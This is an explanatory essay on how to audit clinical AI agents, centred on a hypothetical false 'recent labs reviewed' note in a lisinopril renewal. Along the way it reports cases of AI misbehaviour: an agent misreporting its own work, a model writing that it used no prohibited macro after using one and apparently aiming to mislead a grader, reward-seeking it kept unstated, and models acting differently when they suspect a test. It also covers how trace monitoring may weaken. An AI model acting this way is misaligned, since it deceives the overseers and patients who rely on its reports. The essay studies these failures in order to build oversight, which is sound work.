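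In another test, each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the phrase in the question that supported each one. The researchers blanked out one phrase at a time and asked again. Only about 10 per cent of these removals changed the answer. This suggests that the models didn't base their answers on many of the facts they cited, but it is weaker evidence than the hint test. A good exam question contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a physician who relied on all of them would often reach the same answer with one missing. A separate test found almost no tendency to favour options in a particular position, unlike the early work by Turpin and colleagues.

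Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians rated the models differently on accuracy and potential harm, while the lay raters liked all three about equally. Patients may therefore have trouble noticing a weak explanation, and even more trouble noticing an unfaithful one.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested whether traces reflect changes to the facts of a case. They altered clinical details in exam questions, such as changing "mild" to "severe" or "reports fever" to "does not report fever". Across the 11 models whose traces they could examine, 72.9 per cent of these changes neither altered the answer nor showed up in the trace. When they changed a question about acute mountain sickness to one about chronic mountain sickness, Llama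 3.1 8B went on reasoning about the acute form. The unchanged answers were not necessarily mistakes, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 altered questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 per cent of them. But a trace that doesn't reflect the patient's actual details is poor evidence that the model considered them.

Xu and colleagues then damaged the traces, such as by deleting or reordering steps, and had the models continue from the damaged text. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of 14 models. Nine open models also did about as well, at the median, without writing any reasoning. They call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They reserve "unfaithful" for reasoning that also misdescribes what did drive the answer, and they don't claim to have shown that. Most of the models were small and much less capable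 than those on sale in late 2026, and multiple-choice questions leave little room for reasoning to matter.

There is little evidence from realistic clinical work. In *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed the available tests and judged faithfulness the weakest area. They found only one clinical study that removed parts of the reasoning to see whether the answer changed, though their search wasn't exhaustive. The two medical studies above tested faithfulness with exam questions, and neither followed an agent from reading a patient's chart to placing an order.

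Some research on agents is relevant to the original false note, "recent labs reviewed". *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined emails between trading agents, some of which falsely claimed to have made payments. The agents could have verified the payments in a ledger, which they had often consulted recently, but they sent most emails containing factual claims without checking those claims. The study could not establish why, but it makes the false lisinopril note seem less unusual. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) includes an automatic check for a related fault in clinical agents. It flags any action that cites evidence the agent could not see. A clinic could use such a check to catch the false note before it reached the chart, but the check would not help with the variant in which the agent saw the potassium result and cited the blood pressure.

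### Access to a readable trace

An auditor may have only a summary of the trace, because some developers of closed models show customers nothing more. The auditor then has to ask whether the summary matches the trace and whether the trace matches what determined the action. Outsiders have few ways to check the summary against the trace. A hospital could require the vendor to keep the full trace for investigations, but it would have to negotiate this before anything went wrong.

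Future traces may also be harder to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) explains that when developers train a reasoning model by rewarding correct final answers, they shape the trace only through its contribution to those answers, so nothing requires it to remain good English. The paper lists drift away from legible English as a threat to oversight that relies on reading traces, along with training that puts pressure on the trace itself and designs that reason in internal numbers instead of words. A clinic using a model of the last kind could keep a flawless action log and have no written reasoning to go with it.

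Models sometimes also write in their traces that they may be in a test. If they behave differently when they suspect a test, a faithfulness rate measured in a laboratory may not hold in a clinic. For 11 of their 15 models, Gema and colleagues found such remarks in fewer than 5 per cent of traces in every condition, but for Kimi K2.6 the figure was as high as 14.1 per cent. Excluding those traces barely changed their results, though this method misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

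The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, has been tracking these problems under the heading of monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

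### The case for reading traces

Traces still have some value. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word fragment it produces. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person does with long division. Korbak therefore argues that difficult tasks force models to put their reasoning into text, and adds that models struggle to keep information out of their traces even when instructed to. On such tasks the trace is part of the computation, so corrupting it should make the answer worse.

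The medical results are consistent with this. A model that can answer an exam question immediately doesn't need its trace, which would explain why Xu and colleagues could corrupt the trace with little effect. A model might need its trace for a patient with failing kidneys, six interacting drugs and contradictory test results. But the lisinopril renewal is an easy case. Comparing a potassium level of 5.9 with an upper limit of about 5.0 takes one step, and a model could do it, or fail to, without writing anything. Clinics are likely to automate routine decisions like this first, and the traces for those decisions may reveal the least.

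*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes trace monitoring as effective for detecting misbehaviour, though possibly fragile as training methods change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that traces are imperfect but considers them often meaningfully correlated with a model's high-level reasoning. Both organisations have an interest in the method's success, but their claims are reasonable and modest. A monitor can be useful if it catches a good share of bad actions across thousands of cases, but a medical board reviewing a single case needs to know why the agent acted as it did.

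*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint experiments themselves, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because every explanation leaves something out and an omission is not the same as a false account. That seems right about the word "faithful", but it is of limited help to an investigator. If the clinic's prompt tipped the agent toward the renewal, a trace that accurately describes the blood pressure but omits the prompt leaves out the part for which somebody could be held responsible.

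Traces are more useful as evidence against an agent than in its favour. If the trace in the lisinopril case read "no time to query labs, will note as reviewed", an investigator would have good reason to take it seriously, because training on final answers does little to encourage a model to produce false incriminating passages. An innocent-looking trace would be much weaker evidence, since a model could produce one whatever the real cause of the action.

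### Human reasons and cross-examination

It would be unfair to hold agents to a standard that physicians don't meet. In *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?*, Zohny points out that much clinical judgement relies on intuition and mental shortcuts that clinicians can't fully explain. AMIE, a Google system for clinical conversations, sets out its steps and cites guidelines more systematically than most clinicians do. Zohny concedes that some of AMIE's reasoning may be justification after the fact, and suggests giving more weight to its citations, which readers can check.

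Psychologists ran something close to the hint experiment on people decades ago. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, so they would have scored zero by Young's formula. When asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly all said it had not.

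People will even defend choices they didn't make, an effect known as choice blindness. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographed faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenters used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they often gave reasons, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had. Neither experiment tested professionals on decisions they had trained for, and a physician looking at a potassium of 5.9 has a much better reason available than a shopper comparing identical stockings. Still, a physician's sincere explanation of a decision may not identify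 what caused it.

Cross-examination doesn't remove this limitation, but much of its value comes from questions about what a person did, knew and usually does. Suppose a physician had written the false lisinopril note. A lawyer could ask what the potassium value was, produce the access log showing that nobody opened the results, and ask how many renewals the physician had signed that afternoon. The physician might admit to signing forty in ten minutes, or recall a phone call with the patient that wasn't recorded in the chart. A court can often decide a negligence claim on these answers without discovering what really led the physician to write the note, because the legal standard is what a careful physician would have done.

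Questioning a model produces much less of this. A model ordinarily keeps no memory of a finished task except what the surrounding software stores. To ask it about the renewal a year later, an investigator would have to give it the log. The model would then compose an explanation from documents the investigator already had, so it could not add an unrecorded fact like the forgotten telephone call.

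Leading questions, the cross-examiner's main tool, are another problem. They work on a person partly because the person has a recollection to defend and faces penalties for perjury, neither of which is true of a model. A single line was enough to move three top models to a wrong medical answer in most cases. A patient's lawyer might well get a model to agree that the clinic's prompt caused the renewal, and the clinic's lawyer might then get it to agree that the prompt was irrelevant.

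An investigator can test a model in a way that is impossible with a physician. If somebody has preserved the right version, the investigator can give the same case to a thousand fresh copies, each without access to the others' answers, and change one fact at a time. These counterfactual tests, like tools that read a model's internal activity, are valuable because they don't depend on the model's own explanation. For testimony, the lawyer would do better to question the medical director who approved the renewal protocol and the engineer who wrote the prompt. They can explain under oath why they let the agent renew lisinopril without requiring a potassium check, although they know no more than anyone else about why it renewed this prescription.

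## What can be tested without relying on the stated reasons?

An investigator who distrusts an agent's account of the lisinopril renewal can experiment on the agent instead. The basic experiment is the counterfactual test, which changes one fact in the case between runs. It requires a preserved copy of the model and a log detailed enough to rebuild the case.

### Rerunning the renewal

In the original case, the agent never requested the laboratory results, so the investigator tests whether it would still have renewed the drug if it had seen the potassium result. The investigator sets up a copy of the agent with the model version, prompt and settings from the log. A simulated records system gives the copy the same medication list, allergies and blood pressure as in the original case, and a simulated pharmacy accepts orders without dispensing anything.

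A single rerun proves little, because the agent's choices vary from run to run. The investigator runs the unchanged case 200 times, then another 200 times with one dated line added to the retrieved chart, "potassium 5.9 mmol/L". Because any extra laboratory result might make the agent more cautious, the investigator also does 200 control runs with a normal potassium of 4.2 mmol/L instead. The table gives two invented sets of results.

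| Chart the agent sees | Renewals out of 200, agent A | Renewals out of 200, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| As on the day | 196 | 196 |
| With potassium 5.9 added | 8 | 193 |
| With potassium 4.2 added | 195 | 195 |

Agent A responds to a high potassium result when it sees one. Its fault is in retrieving the result, and the clinic could fix that by making the laboratory query compulsory. The same fix wouldn't help with agent B, because it renews the drug whatever the potassium level. The clinic would also have to worry about every patient whose abnormal results agent B did retrieve.

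Real results may fall in between. Suppose the agent renewed in 120 of the 200 runs with the high potassium. The added line clearly affects the decision, since the renewal rate dropped from 98 to 60 per cent, but the agent would still more likely than not have renewed this prescription. That could matter to a court asking whether the missing query caused the harm.

A fact may have influenced the decision even if changing it makes no difference. In the variant where the agent retrieved the 5.9 and renewed anyway, the prompt discouraged refusals and the patient had sent a message about getting time off work. If either was enough on its own to make the agent renew, removing only one would not change the renewal rate, so the investigator also has to remove both together. Testing every combination of two possible influences takes four versions of the case, but ten would take 1,024, so somebody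 has to decide which are worth testing.

Rerunning an agent can show how the system tends to behave, but even a clear result can't establish exactly what happened in the original decision, which was one run with its own random choices. The action log is still the only record of that run, and the reruns help an investigator interpret it.

Researchers already edit clinical cases this way, though mostly to study answers and diagnoses rather than orders. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked models to make the smallest plausible change to an exam question that would lead to a specified different answer. For a question about the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner dosed by weight, one model changed the patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, and the answer changed as it should. In another question, a model changed the patient's sex, which was also a realistic edit, but the answer stayed the same. An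 investigator should therefore establish in advance, preferably from a guideline, that the edited fact ought to matter.

*MedEinst* (2026) uses pairs of cases to test for the Einstellung effect, the tendency to apply a familiar solution where it no longer fits. In one pair, the long description of symptoms stays the same while the patient's history changes from a collapsed lung to a blood clot in a deep vein. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) measures how much an edit changes a system's confidence in a diagnosis. Measuring confidence is more sensitive than checking whether the diagnosis changes, because a finding can lower confidence from, say, 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the diagnosis.

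### Decision2Care

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Decision2Care, an agent that makes such tests easy. The agent makes all its decisions without writing text. Its decision model takes the information gathered so far and outputs probabilities, either for a list of options, such as possible diagnoses, or for a yes-or-no question, such as whether to order a particular test now. A separate program, the controller, then applies fixed rules to these probabilities. It carries out the most probable action, and it orders a test if the probability for ordering it is at least 0.5.

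The log contains every question, the information the model was given with each one, the probability of each option and the rule the controller applied. A renewal agent built this way might have logged "retrieve laboratory results now: 0.31". An investigator would see that the query was one of the options and that the controller skipped it because 0.31 is below the threshold of 0.5.

Bao and colleagues ran Decision2Care on the records of 546 past emergency admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 12 diseases. On average, it reached the recorded diagnosis in 86.5 per cent of cases. A text-writing agent scored between 86.1 and 91.7 per cent, depending on which of three language models it used. Decision2Care took a median of 2.2 seconds per case, compared with more than 90 for the text-writing agent, and cost about a quarter of a cent per case. The 600 lisinopril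 reruns would therefore cost about $1.50 with Decision2Care and about $90 with the most expensive text-writing agent. Even $90 is very little for an investigation into a patient's injury.

One patient came in with abdominal pain soon after surgeons had removed the gallbladder. From the history alone, the model gave a probability of 0.89 to inflammation of the removed gallbladder and 0.05 to a blood clot in the lungs. The probability of a clot, the correct diagnosis, rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can follow these steps much as hospital staff do when they meet to discuss a missed diagnosis.

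Bao and colleagues also repeated decisions with some evidence withheld, because the log records how the probabilities changed but not what the final diagnosis depended on. In 37 patients with pancreatitis, removing two enzyme results that doctors use to diagnose the disease lowered accuracy by 54.1 percentage points, while removing any other source made no difference. When they withheld electrolyte, kidney and glucose results, the average probability of ordering electrolyte replacement fell by 0.33. This is close to the reverse of the lisinopril test, since potassium is an electrolyte.

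Decision2Care was at least 70 per cent confident in 269 of its diagnoses, and four of those were wrong. Bao and colleagues traced each error to a single imaging report that had sharply raised the agent's confidence. Without that report, the agent diagnosed three of the four cases correctly. In the fourth, an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent adopted that as its diagnosis although the patient had pancreatitis. The agent had never ordered the enzyme test for pancreatitis. Adding the test result didn't correct the diagnosis, but it lowered the agent's confidence to 62 per cent, which was low enough to send the case to a clinician.

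This is a more useful explanation than most reasoning traces offer, but part of the decision is still hard to explain. Anyone can apply the controller's rules by hand and confirm that a probability led to an action. It is as hard to establish why the model produced that probability as it is with any other neural network, and the withholding experiments help only for the evidence that someone thought to withhold.

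The study was also retrospective, so the agent could retrieve only results that clinicians had obtained at the time. Nobody acted on its decisions, so the study can't show whether patients would have done better or worse. It counted the recorded diagnosis as correct, which was doubtful in one of the four confident errors. In that case, a scan the day after gallbladder surgery showed bleeding, which the agent gave as the diagnosis, but the hospital had recorded the inflammation that led to the operation. The diagnostic cases came from one hospital, and Bao and colleagues say that the confidence threshold needs to be validated at each hospital that wants to use it. They also call for prospective studies of how clinicians would use the log and what reviewing it would cost.

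### Fixed options and checkable rules

Decision2Care is easier to audit partly because it can do less. It chooses from menus, so it can't order a test that doesn't exist, and its drug orders have to pass fixed checks. For a patient with appendicitis and a recorded antibiotic allergy, the allergy check flagged the agent's first two choices and passed the third, and all three appear in the log.

Xu and colleagues propose an architecture, the Clinical Harness, that would put similar limits on more flexible agents. The agent suggests the next step, and the surrounding software decides whether to permit it. Designers specify the permitted steps in advance, along with each step's required inputs, its fallback and any point at which a clinician must decide. If the agent attempts anything else, the process stops. Each rule has a named owner, so an investigator would know whom to ask about it.

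For lisinopril, a rule might allow a renewal only if the log contains a potassium result from the past year that is below 5.5 mmol/L, and otherwise pass the request to a clinician. This rule would have stopped the renewal whatever the agent's reasons. The software could also write the chart note itself from the log, and include "recent labs reviewed" only after a laboratory query. Xu and colleagues have not tested their design. They recommend running it silently at first, recording what it would have blocked without affecting care.

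These restrictions make the agent less flexible. If another hospital tested the patient's potassium last week and sent the result in a scanned letter, an unrestricted agent could read the letter, but the rule would block the renewal because there is no laboratory entry. If the menu offers only "renew for 90 days" and "refuse", the agent cannot prescribe two weeks' supply and repeat the test, as a careful physician might, unless a designer included that option. Bao and colleagues suggest letting a generative model propose extra options for the decision model to score. This would restore some flexibility, but the menu could then contain a bad option that no person had approved.

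Every blocked request takes up a clinician's time, and a patient may run out of tablets while waiting. Xu and colleagues warn that a technically correct safeguard can still fail if it burdens staff with alerts.

The effect on accuracy is harder to judge. Decision2Care was less accurate than the text-writing agent when that agent used either of the two stronger language models, and most of the difference came from patients with inflamed gallbladders. But Decision2Care's accuracy on those patients rose from 77.7 to 87.8 per cent when it used another decision model with the same menus, so the menus were probably not the main cause of the difference.

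For a routine renewal, the rules are worth the inconvenience because the important checks are few and easy to write down. The rules help much less with complicated patients. If they settle almost everything in a renewal, though, conventional software could do most of the work, and the clinic would have less reason to buy an agent that uses a language model.

### Reviewing a sample of cases

Where no rule can check a decision, a clinic can ask physicians to review completed cases. Suppose they examine n randomly chosen renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

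$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a review of n cases finds no errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate p is about 3/n. This follows from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The upper bound is therefore 1.2 per cent if a review of 250 cases finds no errors, and 0.3 per cent for 1,000 cases. Utah's renewal pilot uses samples of about this size.

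If physicians review 1,000 renewals and find no serious errors, they still can't rule out an error rate of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, an agent that handles 100,000 renewals a year would make 300 serious errors. To lower the upper bound to 0.01 per cent, physicians would have to review 30,000 cases without finding a serious error.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same and that reviewers notice every serious error. If the vendor updates the model, the old cases provide little evidence about the new version. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, the bound doubles to 6/n. Reviewers who read only the chart note in the lisinopril case would have missed the error, so reviewers also need the action log and the laboratory results.

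Once an agent is in regular use, a clinic might review a random 10 per cent of its cases. Each error then has a 90 per cent chance of escaping review, and the chance of catching at least one of k errors is

$$1 - 0.9^k$$

The chance that the sample includes at least one error is 41 per cent if there are five errors and 90 per cent if there are 22. With 22 errors, the clinic will probably discover that it has a problem, but the sample will include only about two of the 22 affected patients on average. The other 20 could be harmed without anyone having reviewed their cases. Random sampling can support an estimate of how often the system fails, but it leaves most patients' prescriptions unchecked.

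Reviewing the riskiest cases finds more errors than reviewing the same number at random. Decision2Care's confidence threshold flagged 277 of the 546 admissions for review, and these included 67 of its 71 wrong diagnoses. A random sample of that size would have caught about 36. But reviewing only flagged cases doesn't show how often the agent is wrong when it is confident, so a clinic also needs to review a random sample of the rest.

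If a discovered error left a pattern in the log, the clinic can search for others like it. After finding the lisinopril case, it could search for every renewal sent without a laboratory query and every renewal in which the agent had received a potassium result above 5.5. This would cover all patients instead of a tenth of them. The search wouldn't find errors that leave no such pattern, like overlooking a hint of kidney trouble in a patient's message.

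### Reading a model's internal activity

Counterfactual tests use only a model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers study its activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes before it produces each word. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how one copy of the model converts an activation into a short text and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards texts that allow a close reconstruction. The process does not directly require the texts to be true, though they became more informative as training went on.

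Two of their examples resemble the lisinopril case. In the first, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own figure. A separate method, which estimates how much internal features contribute to an answer, supported this account. In the second, Claude Mythos Preview used a programming shortcut called a macro, which its instructions prohibited, then added a line to its script saying that it had used none. The texts suggested that it was thinking about how to mislead whoever graded the task, though it had not written this anywhere. An investigator of the lisinopril case would want to know whether similar unstated reasoning led to the words "recent labs reviewed".

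Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing the text they read from a model's activations would change its answers. They told Claude Opus 4.6 in its prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and a user then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text, converted the edit back into activations and added it to the running model, which began to give odd numbers much more often. This counterfactual test inside the model is good evidence that the text had captured something that influenced the answer. In principle, an investigator could use the same method to test whether the clinic's prompt influenced the refusals.

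The tool is far from dependable, however. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor tried to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the tool, a large improvement over less than 3 per cent without it.

The most important limit Anthropic reports is that the tool's explanations can be wrong. They sometimes include details that appear nowhere in the text the model was reading. An auditor can catch these by checking the text, but false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to detect. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes instead of trusting single claims, and try to confirm their findings by other methods. The tool is also too expensive to run on every word of a long transcript.

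A court would usually need details, such as "the model noticed the 5.9 and disregarded it", rather than themes, such as "the model was thinking about medication safety". *How robust are natural language autoencoders* independently tested Anthropic's version of the method and found that it made plausible claims about a text's theme 64 per cent of the time, but about specific details only 24 per cent of the time. The paper also describes a version trained on deliberately false explanations of a small model. That version reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible, so a good reconstruction score does not guarantee that an explanation is true.

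Other interpretability methods have similar problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained settings. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. An expert who presents evidence from these methods should at least show that the same tool doesn't report findings in cases where none exist.

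Developers keep improving the tools. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a better way to pick out the concepts a model represents midway through its computation, but asks readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitoring tools that inspect activations more urgent. All of these tools need access to the model's activations. A hospital using a closed model over the internet doesn't have that access, so it would depend on the developer to run the tools.

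The tools could also show whether counterfactual tests are realistic. In one set of coding tests, Anthropic's tool found signs in 16 per cent of transcripts that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this down. In ordinary conversations the figure was below 1 per cent. An agent with the same unwritten suspicion might refuse the lisinopril renewal in a simulated clinic and approve it in a real one.

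For now, this kind of evidence is most useful for deciding what to test next. If the patient's difficulty getting time off work came up repeatedly in the texts from the lisinopril run, the investigator could delete the message about it from the case and run the case another 200 times.

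## Can a clinician vouch for an agent's work by signing it?

Most medical AI systems today prepare an order or a note that a licensed clinician has to approve. The clinician who approves it is as responsible for it as if they had done the work themselves. In the lisinopril case, the agent would draft the 90-day renewal and the line "recent labs reviewed, no contraindication", but nothing would reach the pharmacy until the clinician of record clicked "approve".

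The American Medical Association wants to keep it this way. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "physicians have to be in the loop". The law is mostly based on the same assumption. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), the health lawyer James Hennessy explains that only licensed professionals may provide medical services, so physicians who use AI remain accountable to state licensing boards. He adds that there is too little case law to predict how courts will divide the blame.

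This arrangement is attractive because it seems to restore all five functions of the signature without any new law. The physician may also know things about the patient that aren't in the chart, and has a reason to reject a badly designed tool because their own licence is at risk.

But these advantages depend on the physician checking the work. Sarangi and Datta point out that a "human in the loop" doesn't guarantee oversight. They say the clinician needs enough information, time and competence to review the output, and the authority to override it, reject it or refer it to someone else. For the lisinopril renewal, competence is the easiest condition to meet, because any primary care physician knows that the drug can raise potassium. The physician would also need to see the potassium result. Authority is harder to judge from outside, because a physician may have every right to refuse a renewal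 but be reluctant to do so if the clinic counts approvals per hour.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this bias among 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

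The physicians with error-free advice chose the right diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the group given flawed advice in three of the six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it got only about 62 per cent of the other three right. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than anyone is likely to spend on a refill. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how the physicians would have done alone.

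*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on dermatology questions. They answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, which is good evidence for giving physicians such a tool.

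The CORA results are weaker evidence that physicians can catch the tool's mistakes. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had answered 48 of those 92 correctly on their own, but only 31 after seeing CORA's answer. By the same counts, CORA was right 87.5 per cent of the time, so it would have scored higher without the physicians. This gives some support to a JAMA opinion piece, described by Axios, in which the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and others argue that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at many tasks, and that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes.

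An older experiment suggests that experience helps but is not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The table compares error rates in the three studies.

| Study | Error rate without wrong advice | Error rate with wrong advice |
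|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, written cases | 9.5% (correct advice) | 23.9% (advice wrong in half the cases) |
| Chanda and colleagues, questions CORA got wrong | 48% (no advice) | 66% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | 17.7% (correct advice) | 54.5% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 20.3% (correct advice) | 80.2% |

In the CORA study, when physicians had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer. If they thought at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so some may have been generous because CORA had already persuaded them. Still, the phrase "recent labs reviewed" refers the reader to evidence, as a citation does, and a busy physician may trust that evidence without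 checking it.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises the experiment most like approving an agent's draft, by Biro and colleagues (2025). In a simulation, twenty primary care physicians edited AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained errors, and the physicians missed two thirds of these on average. Only one physician dealt with all four. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty replies unedited. Yet 90 per cent of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

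Missing information is particularly hard to catch. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from consultations, explains that a reader can see and correct a wrong statement but has to notice an omission unprompted. It also reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But in simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. A clinician editing a note of their own consultation can also compare it with what they remember, whereas a physician approving a renewal may not have seen the patient for months.

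Better screens can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians consulted ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on scores from three other AI models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's. For the lisinopril renewal, though, the light might well be green unless the other models could see the laboratory results.

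Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer. In the randomised trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers couldn't distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests the physicians weren't simply copying its assessments, but the analysis didn't test whether they would notice a wrong one.

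All the experiments with planted errors had far higher error rates than a clinic would tolerate. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one renewal out of 200, its reviewer will approve long runs of correct work between mistakes and may come to expect the next renewal to be correct too.

### One minute per renewal

Suppose a physician has to review one renewal a minute. For the lisinopril patient, the screen shows only the agent's summary: lisinopril 20 mg once daily, 90 tablets, blood pressure 128/82, "recent labs reviewed, no contraindication".

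In a minute, the physician can read this twice and confirm that the dose is ordinary, that the blood pressure is under control and that 90 tablets will last 90 days. The only false statement is the one about the laboratory results, and the physician could not tell that it is false from this screen, even with ten minutes to read it.

To check, the physician has to open the patient's results in the records system. If that takes another 90 seconds, each renewal takes two and a half minutes, and the physician can finish 24 an hour. Since 60 arrive every hour, 36 patients an hour would be left waiting. The physician will probably open the results only for renewals that look unusual, and this one looks routine.

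The clinic could solve this problem by changing the screen. If the software displayed "potassium 5.9 mmol/L, normal range 3.5 to 5.0, three weeks ago", taken directly from the records system, most physicians would notice it within seconds. The screen could also show from the action log that the agent never requested laboratory results. But somebody would have to decide in advance that potassium matters for this drug, and a fixed rule could then block the renewal without a physician. A physician is most useful for problems that nobody anticipated, such as a patient's message about feeling faint, and these are hard to find in a minute.

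The wording of the approval matters too. If the physician signs the agent's note as it stands, "recent labs reviewed" becomes the physician's own false statement. The physician could truthfully sign something narrower, such as "approved on the basis of the agent's summary; laboratory results not checked". That would warn the next physician, but it would also show that the signature provides little assurance.

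### Signatures without review at Cigna

ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes how physicians at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, signed claim denials in bulk. In a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a computer compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. Claims that didn't match went to one of Cigna's medical directors, who are physicians, to be denied.

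According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors signed off on denials in batches without seeing patient records. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

One of these denials concerned a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician. He received a letter, signed by a medical director, stating that the test was not medically necessary. The director was a real, licensed person but, according to ProPublica, had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. Van Terheyden appealed. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid for it.

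Cigna disputes much of this. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also stressed that the reviews happen after treatment, so they affect payment, not care. The Cigna Group states that 94 per cent of claims that go through PxDx are paid automatically, and that the process is simple code matching without algorithms or AI. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

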